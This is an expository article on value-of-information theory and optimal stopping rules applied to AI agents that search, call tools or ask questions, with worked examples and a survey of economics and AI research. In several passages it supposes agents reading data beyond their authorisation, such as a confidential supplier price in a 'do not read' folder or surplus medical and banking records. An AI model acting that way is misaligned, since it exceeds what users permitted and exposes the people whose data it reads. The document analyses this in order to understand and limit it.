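# When an AI agent should stop gathering information it does not need

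## What information is worth and what "not needed" means

An AI agent that can search the web, read files, call other software or ask its user questions must repeatedly decide whether it knows enough to act. When a customer tells a banking assistant to "check my balance", one query to the bank's records answers the request, but the assistant may also fetch the transaction history, the savings account and the card details. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a benchmark of excess data access.

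Decision theorists worked out in the middle of the twentieth century when further information is worth having. Safety researchers have a separate reason to care, which is that knowledge helps with almost any goal, so an agent may come to gather it as an instrumental goal, one pursued only because it serves other goals. One possible restraint is a price on information, meaning any cost the agent pays to acquire it, whether per call, per unit of text or per sensitive item. How far a price can restrain an agent depends on what "not needed" means. It may mean that the information was not worth its cost to the agent, or that the agent had no legitimate reason to read it.

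### Agents, tool calls and training

An agent is anything that takes in information about its environment and acts on that environment. According to the textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (artint.info), what an agent does at any moment depends on its prior knowledge and its past interactions with its environment, among other things. An observation is a piece of information the agent receives, and an action is anything it can do, including searching or asking a question. Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the agent's objective.

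Most agents in current research run on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines an LLM agent as a system in which the model itself directs the process and its use of tools, whereas a "workflow" follows steps that a programmer set in advance. A tool here is any operation the model can request, such as a database query or a web search. *How tool use works*, also from Anthropic, explains that the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and its arguments. Other software carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads before writing again. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a tool call or reaches a limit. So when an LLM agent decides that it knows enough, it simply makes no further tool calls.

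Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by letting it act many times, rewarding the outcomes, and making actions that led to high reward more likely. If the reward includes no penalty for searching, training gives the agent no direct reason to search less.

### The formulas

The value of information is the expected utility of the best choice after learning something, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. It leaves out any utility lost in getting the information, which the agent subtracts afterwards.

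Suppose the agent is unsure about some fact θ, for instance which of two accounts the customer means. It holds a belief b, which gives each possibility a probability b(θ), and each available choice a has a utility U(a, θ). If the agent has to choose at once, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(θ) · U(a, θ) ]

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. Now let the agent make a query q first. It expects answer y with probability p(y), and each answer would turn its belief into a new one, b′, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence. The query usually gives imperfect information, and its value is

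VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b′) − V(b)

with the sum running over the possible answers. Perfect information reveals θ outright, and its value is

VPI = Σ b(θ) · [ max over a of U(a, θ) ] − V(b)

The maximum is now inside the sum because an agent with the information can make the best choice for each possibility, instead of making one choice to cover them all.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this reasoning to assistants that can ask their user questions. Their agent asks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c, where c is a penalty for each question, and commits to an action once this difference is not positive for any question. To calculate VoI, the LLM assigns probabilities to what the user might want, predicts how the user would answer, and then assigns the probabilities again assuming each answer.

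The textbook chapter *The Value of Information and Control* (artint.info) gives a weather example in which the best umbrella policy has an expected utility of 77 when the agent sees only a forecast and 91 when it knows the actual weather. Perfect information is therefore worth 14, and no better forecast can be worth more than that. In this theory, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns, and it is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. I. J. Good proved a related theorem in 1967, that a coherent agent never prefers to ignore free evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces forerunners of that theorem to 1931.

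The value of information also depends on when it arrives. In the textbook's other example, someone may have tampered with a fire alarm. Knowing whether they did is worth 1.3 if the agent finds out before deciding whether to call for help, and 1.7 if it finds out earlier, before deciding whether to check for smoke.

When the decision-maker cares about risk, the literature measures the value of information in two ways. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected increase in utility, which goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer, from the most that one should pay for the information, which goes back to Howard. The formulas above use the expected increase in utility.

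### A worked example

An agent must choose between options A and B, exactly one of which is right. A right choice scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. The agent gives A a probability of 0.7, so if it chooses now, it picks A and expects 0.70 points. An oracle that named the right option would raise this to 1. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.30 points, and the agent should refuse any test that deducts more than that, however accurate the test is.

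Suppose the agent can now run a test that identifies the right option 80% of the time, whichever option that is. The test points to A with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, which raises the probability of A to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. It points to B with probability 0.38, which raises the probability of B to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, so the agent switches to B. The expected payoff with the test is 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80. The test is worth 0.10, all of which comes from the 38% of cases in which the agent switches.

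What would one more test be worth, if its errors are independent of the earlier ones?

| What the agent has seen | Probability of A | Expected payoff now | Expected payoff after one more test | Value of that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| One result for A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| One result for B | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

After a result for A, testing again is worth nothing because no result could change the agent's choice. A second result for A would confirm it, and a result for B would cancel the first result and return A to 0.7, where it still beats B. After a result for B, the test is worth more than it was at the start. A result for A would switch the agent's choice back to A, and another result for B would raise B to about 0.87.

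At a price of 0.05 per test, an agent that looks one test ahead would buy the first test, stop if the result favours A, and buy another if it favours B. This is a simple stopping rule, which tells the agent whether to gather more information or act, given what it has learned so far. Looking only one test ahead can miss the value of several tests together. After a result for A, one more test is worth nothing, but two more are together worth about 0.03, because two results for B would outweigh the one for A.

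A test can also reduce uncertainty without having any value. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss carries one bit. After a result for A, one more test would remove about 0.10 bits of uncertainty on average about which option is right, but the agent would gain nothing from it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticise assistants that choose questions by expected information gain for this reason. Such an assistant may rate a question highly even if the answer has no bearing on the task, and the measure ignores the burden on the user. Their alternative compares the expected reward of asking with that of acting at once. It also allows for users who correct a wrong action without being prompted, and when corrections are easy, asking often has no calculated advantage over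 acting first.

The value of a test also depends on the stakes. If the payoffs are ten times larger and every probability stays the same, the first test is worth 1.0 instead of 0.1. A deduction of 0.15 per test would stop the agent from testing at the lower stakes, but it is small compared with the test's value at the higher stakes. Dong and colleagues tested this contrast with a guessing game in which naming the right animal is worth 1 and naming the right disease is worth 10. An agent that asks questions until its confidence passes a fixed threshold treats both cases the same unless someone tunes the threshold for each. Across four kinds of task, the agent that calculated the value of each question matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, on a score that already subtracts a penalty for asking.

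### Wasteful and unauthorised gathering

Wasteful gathering is acquiring information that is worth less to the agent's own objective than the resources used to get it. Unauthorised gathering is acquiring information or access that the task did not require or the user did not permit, whether or not it helps the agent's objective. If a user has explicitly opened a set of files to the agent, reading them is authorised even if the task did not require them. More often, the user has only stated a task, and authorisation is usually judged by what that task required.

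Whether information is useful for a task and whether the agent may read it are separate questions. Suppose a programmer gives a coding assistant access to a project folder and asks it to correct one spelling mistake, and the assistant reads forty files that could not affect the correction. It had permission to read them all, but doing so was wasteful because each file took time and money to process. Now suppose a manager asks an assistant to draft an offer to a supplier, and someone has misfiled the supplier's confidential minimum price in a folder marked "do not read". The document would improve the offer, so it has a high value of information by the formulas above, but the assistant still has no right to open it.

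*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the second case. It represents a decision as a diagram of causes and effects, and defines a variable as having value of information if letting the agent see it before deciding would raise the best expected utility the agent can reach. It then proves a test that uses only the diagram. If no open path of dependence links the variable to the utility that the decision affects, once the agent's decision and its other observations are held fixed, the variable has no value in any model with that diagram. If a path stays open, the variable has value in at least one such model.

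Their example is a university that predicts the grades of applicants. In the diagram, gender has no effect on grades, so an accurate predictor does not need it. The applicant's high school does affect grades, and race affects which high school an applicant attended. A predictor that makes the best use of the high school will therefore respond to race, although the university wanted accurate predictions that did not treat applicants differently by race. The high school is useful because it predicts grades well, so measuring its usefulness does not reveal the problem. In the example, withholding the high school from the predictor removes the response to race.

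*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets out a decision framework that keeps an agent's beliefs separate from a ledger of its permissions. A user's answer can update the beliefs as usual, but only a verified act of consent or revocation can change the ledger. Even if the agent becomes quite sure that a customer's medical file would help, that does not give it permission to read the file.

Deciding what the task "required" is harder than either definition suggests. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the data that a request literally calls for, the data that a particular user would want the agent to fetch, and the data that company policy or the law permits. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that handle personal records, sets a minimum scope for each task before any model attempts it. The scope covers the sources, fields, time window and file format, and includes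 an item only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. If a task needs two laboratory results, requesting every field in the patient's record is out of scope, because the same tool also accepts a request for those two alone. The benchmark draws on the data-minimisation principle in European privacy law. Security engineers have a similar standard called least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires.

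A standard this strict will sometimes exclude information that would have helped. A customer who asked only for the balance might also want to know about a pending payment in the transaction history. Whether the banking assistant is being wasteful when it reads that history depends on its objective, which the request does not reveal. If training rewarded only a correct balance and put no penalty on calls, reading the history would not affect the reward, and the theory leaves the agent indifferent. Any penalty on calls, however small, would then stop the extra call. If training rewarded the customer's satisfaction with the whole conversation, reading the history may be worthwhile because the customer might ask about a charge next, and a small penalty would not change that.

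Researchers use different experiments to measure wasteful gathering and unauthorised gathering. To test for waste in an RL agent, they can set an exact penalty for each observation and compare the agent's choices with those of an ideal agent. Studies of LLM agents that search test for waste less precisely. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tracks whether agents keep querying a source after calling its results useless, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) examines tool calls on tasks where the model may not need the tool. Neither study tests whether the agent had permission. Benchmarks of access to data and tools measure unauthorised gathering by comparing what the agent fetched with what the task required, and an agent gets no credit if the surplus turned out to be useful. Records of deployed and internally tested systems also mostly concern unauthorised gathering,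 since people tend to write up an incident when an agent has crossed a boundary and seldom work out how useful the information was to it. Some attempts to train or instruct agents to stop target waste by penalising every call, while others target unauthorised gathering by forbidding particular data. A fall in total calls is evidence about unauthorised access only if the forbidden calls are among those that disappeared.

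## Theory: when it is optimal to stop

The agent in the worked example looked one test ahead to decide whether to test again. An optimal stopping rule also accounts for any tests the agent might run after that. Statisticians and economists have worked out such rules for repeated tests of a single question and for a search among separate options. A later model, rational inattention, replaces the list of available tests with information the agent can acquire by the unit.

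### Repeated tests of one question

During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs and counting how often each did better. The standard method fixed the number of rounds in advance, for example at 1,000. Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* that a Navy captain thought this wasteful, because a seasoned officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, who worked in the government's statistical research group, could not solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

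Wald let the number of observations depend on the results, in a method that Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out. After each observation the experimenter accepts one hypothesis, accepts the other, or pays for another observation. Let V(b) again be the best expected payoff from choosing at once with belief b, and let W(b) be the expected payoff if the agent either chooses or continues, whichever is better. With a price c per test,

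W(b) = max{ V(b), Σ p(y) · W(b′) − c }

W appears on both sides because the agent will face the same decision again after the next result. With only two possibilities, the optimal rule is to keep testing while the agent's belief lies between two thresholds and to act as soon as it reaches either one. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as this rule's needs fewer observations on average.

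An agent that looks one step ahead uses V(b′) where the formula has W(b′). It values the next test as if it had to choose immediately afterwards, which can make it stop too early. In the worked example, one more test after a result for A is worth nothing, but two more together are worth about 0.026. The agent would run the second only if the first pointed to B, which happens 26% of the time, so the plan uses 1.26 tests on average. It is worthwhile if each test lowers the agent's payoff by no more than about 0.02. If the agent can keep testing indefinitely, that limit rises to about 0.035.

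| Price per test | Tests bought, one step ahead | Tests bought, optimal rule | Payoff after costs, one step ahead | Payoff after costs, optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.700 | 0.715 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| 0.03 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.846 | 0.863 |

With a penalty of 0.05 per test, the short-sighted rule happens to be optimal. At 0.03, it stops at about 90% accuracy, whereas the optimal rule continues until accuracy reaches 97%. At 0.11, the short-sighted agent never runs a test, because the first one is worth only 0.10 to it.

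The payoffs differ little here, but the error can be larger when one piece of information is useful only for finding another. A folder's index might not answer a user's question, and so have no value when looking one step ahead, but the assistant can use it to choose which file to open. The question-asking agent of Dong and colleagues can make the same error, because it commits to an action once no single question is worth its penalty.

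Barilla (2025), in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, studies an agent that tracks a changing fact. Each update has a fixed cost, plus a cost for what the agent learns. The agent's incentive to learn today depends on everything it expects to learn later, so it may acquire information that could not change its next action. Barilla proves that such an agent eventually either stops learning or updates at regular intervals. The model also allows "learning traps", in which an agent that starts out badly informed never learns anything, although a better-informed agent facing the same costs would keep updating forever.

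### Searching among separate options

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves the problem of an agent that faces a number of closed boxes. Each box contains a prize of unknown size x. For each box, the agent knows the probability distribution of x and the price c of opening it. It may open boxes in any order, stop whenever it likes, and keep the best prize it has found. The boxes could be job offers, shops selling the same product, or technologies a company might develop.

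Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z, which solves

c = E[ max(x − z, 0) ]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize would exceed z, counting zero when it falls short. If the agent already held a prize worth z, the expected improvement from opening the box would equal the price, so the agent would be indifferent between opening it and stopping. The optimal policy is to keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation value until the best prize found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

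Suppose that every prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected improvement over z is then (1 − z)²/2, and setting it equal to the price c gives z = 1 − √(2c). The reservation value is 0.8 at a price of 0.02 and 0.6 at a price of 0.08. With an unlimited supply of such boxes, the agent opens 5 on average at the lower price and 2.5 at the higher one, so quadrupling the price halves the number of boxes opened. If opening a box is free, the reservation value is 1, and the search never ends because no prize exceeds 1.

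The best order in which to open boxes can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies for the same purpose. Alpha would save it 100 or 55 with equal probability, costs 15 to develop and takes one period. Omega would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, costs 20 and takes two periods. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and its expected saving is higher. With interest at 10% per period, a company that could develop only one of them would expect 55.5 from alpha and 19.7 from omega. But a company that can develop them one after the other should start with omega, which gives the plan an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. Omega goes first because its reservation value is higher, at about 58 compared with about 56 for alpha, once the formula for z allows for delay.

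The agent opens Omega first because a very good result there would end the search. How bad a box's bad outcomes are doesn't affect its place in the order, since the agent can always fall back on something else. If each box holds a prize R with probability p and nothing otherwise, its reservation value is R − c/p, where c is the cost of opening it. An agent looking for one particular document should therefore start in the place where p/c is highest, and give up when c exceeds p × R even for the best remaining place.

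Each reservation value depends on only one box, even though the agent is planning a whole sequence. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains why this works by replacing each prize with a "deferred value", the smaller of the prize and the box's reservation value, and letting the agent see the contents for free. For one of the boxes above at a price of 0.02, the average deferred value is 0.48, which is also what opening the box is worth on its own (an average prize of 0.50 minus the price). An agent that follows Weitzman's rule always ends up with the box that has the highest deferred value, so it does not have to work through every possible sequence.

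In Weitzman's problem, looking one step ahead is enough to decide when to stop, though not which box to open first. This is because the boxes are independent. What the agent finds in one box does not change its beliefs about the others, so a box that is not worth opening now will not become worth opening later. In repeated testing, the results bear on the same question, so they change the value of the next test.

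The rule doesn't apply as it stands when files and search results are related, as they often are. Weitzman expected that correlated prizes could make the best strategy very complicated. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts the rule by updating the agent's beliefs after it opens each box and recomputing the reservation values. The rule also fails if the agent may open only some of the boxes, as the example of the company with a single project shows.

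Another difficulty arises when the agent can take an option without inspecting it, as an assistant can when it answers without checking. Suppose a single box holds a prize drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, opening it deducts 0.08 from the payoff, and the agent has a fallback worth 0.1. Under Weitzman's rule, the agent opens the box because its reservation value of 0.6 exceeds 0.1. Opening it has an expected payoff of 0.425, but taking it unopened has an expected payoff of 0.5. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) describes a case with three boxes in which the best order for the second and third depends on what the agent found in the first, so no fixed ranking is optimal in that case.

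### Rational inattention

Wald and Weitzman both assume a given set of tests or boxes. In practice an agent can often choose how closely to look, for instance by skimming a document instead of reading it. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models this with an agent whose actions can depend on observations only through a channel that carries a finite amount of information. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) has no fixed limit. Its agent chooses what to learn and how precisely, and its payoff is reduced for each unit of uncertainty it removes.

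The unit comes from information theory. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a belief is H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log b(θ). Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from observing another,

I = H(b) − Σ p(y) · H(b′)

and its unit is the bit or the nat, depending on the base of the logarithm (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). The agent chooses a source of information and a way of acting on it so as to maximise

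expected utility − λ · I

where λ is the price per unit. It can design any source it likes. If it wants a report that is right 88% of the time, it can have one, and it pays only for the uncertainty that such a report removes.

Matějka and McKay show that the agent's choices then follow a modified version of the logit formula, which economists use widely to model choice:

P(a | θ) = P(a) · e^(U(a, θ)/λ) / Σ P(a′) · e^(U(a′, θ)/λ)

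Here P(a | θ) is the probability of choosing a when the truth is θ, P(a) is the overall probability of choosing a, and the sum runs over all the options. When information is easy to get, the payoffs dominate the formula and the agent nearly always picks the best option. When it is hard to get, the agent relies on what it believed at the start. An optimal agent in this model gathers no unnecessary information. For example, it never acquires two different signals that lead to the same action, because it would not use the distinction between them.

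The formula gives a definite stopping point when there are two equally structured options, a payoff of s for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, states the condition, which comes from work by Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean. Suppose that A is in fact right. Compare the probability that the agent gives to A when it ends up choosing A with the probability that it gives to A when it ends up choosing B. At the optimum, the first is e^(s/λ) times the second. If q is the agent's confidence in whichever option it chooses, the two probabilities are q and 1 − q, so q/(1 − q) = e^(s/λ) and

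q = e^(s/λ) / (1 + e^(s/λ))

The agent learns until its confidence reaches q, and learns nothing if it starts above q. The value of q does not depend on the starting belief. If the agent does learn, that belief affects only how often it ends up favoring each option. With λ = 0.5 per nat and s = 1, q is 0.88. An agent that starts out giving A a probability of 0.7 ends up 88% sure of A in 76% of cases, and 88% sure of B in the rest. An agent that starts at 0.9 gathers no information.

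### Higher stakes weaken a fixed price

If the payoff for the right option rises from 1 to 3 and the price stays at 0.5 per nat, the target rises from 0.88 to 0.998. The agent that started at 0.9 and bought nothing at the lower stakes now learns until it is almost certain. For an agent that starts at 0.7, the whole question contains 0.61 nats of uncertainty, and the amount it buys depends heavily on the stakes:

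| Payoff for the right option | Target confidence | Information bought (nats) | Share of the uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.59 | 97% |

The target stays at 0.88 only if the price of information rises in proportion to the payoff, so a payoff of 3 requires a price of 1.5 per nat. To stop this agent from learning anything, the price must be at least 1.18 per nat when the payoff is 1, and 11.8 when it is 10. The agent starts with only 0.61 nats of uncertainty, so at a price of 0.5 per nat it never spends more than 0.31, the cost of complete certainty, whatever the payoff.

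In Weitzman's problem, too, a fixed price limits search less when the prizes are larger. At a price of 0.08 per box, the agent opens 2.5 boxes on average when prizes range from 0 to 1, and about 7.9 when they range from 0 to 10. Anyone who wants to limit an agent's information gathering with a fixed price therefore has to know in advance how much the agent stands to gain.

### Deciding what to learn

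The full answer to some questions is not worth the information needed to find it. Suppose an agent can choose among 250 options that look equally promising at first, and learns about each one only by trying it. Identifying the best option takes about 8 bits. Identifying any one of the best 25 takes about 3.3 bits, so an agent that needs only a good option has much less to learn.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, build an agent that works out for itself what to aim for. Their setting is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of many options, called arms, and receives a random reward that depends on the arm. A common method for such problems, Thompson sampling, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. When there are very many arms, Thompson sampling spends its time on one untested arm after another. Arumugam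 and Van Roy replace the best arm with a "target action", chosen to minimise

I(environment; target) + β · E[ (reward of best arm − reward of target)² ]

The first term is the number of bits about the environment the agent needs to identify the target, and the second is a penalty for settling for less than the best. The designer sets β. Dividing the expression by β shows that 1/β plays the same role as λ, the weight on information in rational inattention. A low β puts more weight on the number of bits, so the agent aims for something easy to learn.

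At every step the agent draws a sample of environments that fit what it has seen so far. For each one it computes how far every arm falls short of the best. It then uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard procedure from information theory, to find the probabilities of choosing each arm in each environment that minimise the expression. The agent picks one of the sampled environments at random, chooses an arm using the probabilities for that environment, observes the reward and updates its beliefs. The target can therefore change as the agent learns.

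Arumugam and Van Roy compared this agent with Thompson sampling on simulated bandits, some with rewards of 0 or 1 and some with normally distributed rewards. With β near zero the agent chose at random, and with a very high β it behaved like Thompson sampling. At many values in between, it settled on a good-enough arm sooner than an agent could find the best one. At some values it even found the best arm sooner than Thompson sampling, because its targets took fewer bits to learn and still led it to that arm.

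Fixing β at some low values gave strong early results but left the agent with an inferior arm. In a further experiment with 50 arms, Arumugam and Van Roy recomputed β at each step from how much the agent could expect to give up to learn more. This helped clearly when rewards were 0 or 1 and slightly when they were normally distributed.

A follow-up, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), explains that the designer's choice of β corresponds to the slope at one point on the curve of the bits an agent needs against the shortfall it accepts. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the method to agents that act over many steps, with a new target action in each state.

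These methods penalize an agent only for the information its target requires, so an agent that learns 8 bits on the way to a target that needs only 3.3 incurs no penalty for the surplus. They direct curiosity towards useful questions but, unlike Wald's model, do not penalize each observation.

### The dispute over what information costs

Mutual information became the usual cost in these models largely because it makes the mathematics easy. In *The Cost of Information*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) argue that it describes the cost of processing information, not of producing it. In their newspaper example, rational inattention models the effort readers spend taking in the news, whereas Pomatto and colleagues want to model what the newspaper spends gathering it.

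They propose that information should have a constant marginal cost, so that a company which telephones 100 customers pays ten times as much as one which telephones 10. A test that works only half the time should likewise cost half as much. With a technical condition on continuity, these requirements determine the cost up to a set of weights:

C = Σ βᵢⱼ · D(i ‖ j)

The sum runs over pairs of possible truths i and j. D(i ‖ j) measures how strongly the test favours i over j on average when i is true. The weight βᵢⱼ measures how hard i and j are to tell apart, and is unrelated to Arumugam and Van Roy's β.

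In the worked example, the 80% test removes 0.16 nats of uncertainty on average before the agent has seen any results. After one result for A, it removes only 0.07, because less uncertainty is left. If cost were proportional to mutual information, the second test would cost less than half as much as the first. Under Pomatto and colleagues' rule, both tests cost the same, as they would if the agent paid a fixed fee per search or call.

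An agent gathers more information when the payoff is higher, and how much more accurate it becomes also depends on whether it is penalized per test or per nat of information. With a penalty of 0.05 per test, tripling the payoff from 1 to 3 cuts the agent's error rate under Wald's optimal rule from about 10% to about 3%. With a penalty of 0.5 per nat, the same change cuts it from about 12% to about 0.25%.

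Despite these differences, the two approaches are mathematically related. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) cites proofs that some models in which evidence arrives gradually lead to the same choice probabilities as rational inattention, provided that the cost is the average change in some measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (2018) starts from the direct cost of each piece of evidence and derives the total cost, assuming that the agent gathers evidence in the best possible sequence. A cost per test therefore implies a cost of information, but that cost need not be proportional to the nats removed.

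Experiments on people also count against mutual information. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2026) reports that subjects in perception experiments often respond less to higher rewards than mutual information predicts. Csaba points out that, under mutual information, adding a given amount to the payoff difference multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by the same factor, whether the difference started at $1 or $1 million.

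Bloedel and colleagues add that mutual information does not depend on how similar two possibilities are. With the same payoffs and starting beliefs, telling 100 dots from 101 costs no more than telling 100 from 200. They introduce a broader family of costs that includes mutual information but also allows the response to incentives to vary and similar possibilities to be harder to distinguish. Csaba's alternative cost allows an agent to become certain of something, which never happens under the standard cost when payoffs are finite.

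Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, points out that the standard information cost measures how much the final recommendation reveals and leaves out the work of learning the inputs behind it. This problem matters more for agents with access to files. An adviser who recommends one of two insurance plans conveys at most one bit, even if the choice depended on both the customer's future health and the details of each contract. A recommendation can even reveal nothing about each input taken separately. An adviser who reports only whether two coin tosses match has to look at both, but the report gives no information about either coin alone. A penalty on mutual information between the world and the agent's final action would therefore be very small for an assistant that reads a whole medical record to answer yes or no.

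### What the models assume

All of these stopping rules assume that the agent starts with correct probabilities, including for how reliable its sources are. Suppose the agent in the worked example believes that its tests are right 80% of the time when they are right only 60% of the time. At a price of 0.05 per test, it follows the rule that would be optimal if the tests were 80% accurate. It expects to be right about 90% of the time but is right about 69% of the time, slightly less often than if it had picked A without testing. It also buys 1.9 tests on average, which lowers its payoff after costs to 0.60, compared with 0.70 for not testing.

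To tell whether an agent's search was wasteful, an observer needs to know the agent's beliefs as well as its actions. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) applies Weitzman's rule in reverse. If an agent that searches optimally opens one box before another, the first box's reservation value under the agent's beliefs must be at least as high as the second's. An agent with mistaken beliefs may therefore search for a long time and still be acting sensibly given those beliefs, while a short search may have ended early by luck.

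The models also assume that every downside of gathering information is known and counted. If an agent's objective counts computing time but not harm to the people whose records it reads, the agent will read those records too readily. A designer can add a penalty for reading sensitive data, but somebody then has to decide how large it should be, and the right size depends on what the agent could gain from the data.

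Finally, the utility function has to be correct. If the assistant's utility in the supplier example depends only on the quality of the offer it drafts, then under an optimal stopping rule it will open the forbidden folder whenever the expected improvement in the offer outweighs the effort of opening it.

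## Theory: why information is useful for almost any goal

Under the stopping rules above, an agent stops searching because each test, box or bit uses resources. When information is free, an agent that maximises expected utility normally has no reason to refuse it, whatever its goal. Good's theorem proves this, and the worry that AI agents will gather knowledge as an instrumental goal rests largely on the same reasoning.

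### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and can learn the answer to a query q for free before choosing among several options. Good's theorem states that the value of information, VoI(q), is then never negative.

1. Let a* be the option the agent would choose without looking. Its expected utility is V(b).
2. Whatever the answer y, the agent can still choose a* afterwards. It picks the best option under its new belief b′, so V(b′) is at least Σ b′(θ) · U(a*, θ).
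3. Average both sides over the possible answers. The left side becomes Σ p(y) · V(b′), which is what the agent expects if it looks first. On the right, p(y) · b′(θ) is the probability that θ is true and the answer is y. Summing this over the answers gives back b(θ), so the right side becomes V(b).
4. Therefore Σ p(y) · V(b′) ≥ V(b).

The agent strictly gains if it might receive an answer that makes some other option better than a*.

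True information can sometimes lead to a worse result. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to go outside when sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8. Going outside is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so they plan to stay in. Suppose it is windy, and they learn only that it is not raining. They now expect 10 from going outside, so they go out and get 6 instead of 8. Asking whether it was raining was still the right choice. A third of the time the answer is yes and they get 8 indoors, and the rest of the time they go out and average 10. Asking is therefore worth about 9.3 on average, compared with 8 for not asking.

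The theorem also requires the possible answers to be true and not to overlap. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner answers "rose or teal" if it is either of those and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet on the colour wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, so it is a bad bet before asking. But someone who treats either answer as only ruling out one colour will think that teal has an even chance and will always accept the bet, so they would do better not to ask. A listener who knew the owner's habit would realise that "teal or ochre" always means ochre, and would gain from asking. An AI agent can likewise be worse off for reading free search results if it never considers why the search engine returned them.

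Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when the agent is unsure which decision it will face, as long as the agent takes account of which decision it faces once it finds out. An agent can therefore have a reason to collect information before anyone has given it a task.

### When an agent refuses free information

Some agents do not maximise expected utility, and the theorem can fail for them. The economist Maurice Allais described a choice between two ways of being paid for a lottery ticket numbered from 1 to 100:

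| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| Risky | £1m | £0 | £5m |

Allais held that many people choose the safe option here, but would choose the risky one if tickets 1–89 paid nothing under either option. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences, because in both cases tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever option is chosen.

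The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits both. The agent starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p². If £0, £1m and £5m have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, the safe option is worth 1. The risky option has a 0.99 probability of paying at least £1m and a 0.10 probability of paying £5m, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5, or about 0.985. The agent therefore chooses the safe option.

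Now suppose the agent can find out for free whether its ticket is above 89. If the ticket is 89 or below, the two options pay the same. If it is above 89, the risky option is worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, and the agent will switch to it. Looking first therefore leaves the agent with the payoffs of the risky option, which it currently values less than the safe one, so it prefers not to look.

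Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that gathering more evidence is not instrumentally rational when the possible gains do not outweigh the risk of misleading evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) add that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the goal is to form accurate beliefs.

Agents without exact probabilities can also refuse free information. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. An agent that follows the Γ-maximin rule considers every possible proportion and picks the option with the best worst case. It can bet £1m on "yellow or black" or on "yellow or red". It picks "yellow or black", which has a chance of exactly 2/3, because the chance of "yellow or red" could be as low as 1/3.

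Suppose the agent may first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, the chance of red is at least 1/3 while the chance of black could be zero, so the agent will switch to "yellow or red". The agent can foresee that looking will move it from a bet with a 2/3 chance of winning to one that might have only a 1/3 chance, so it would even pay not to look.

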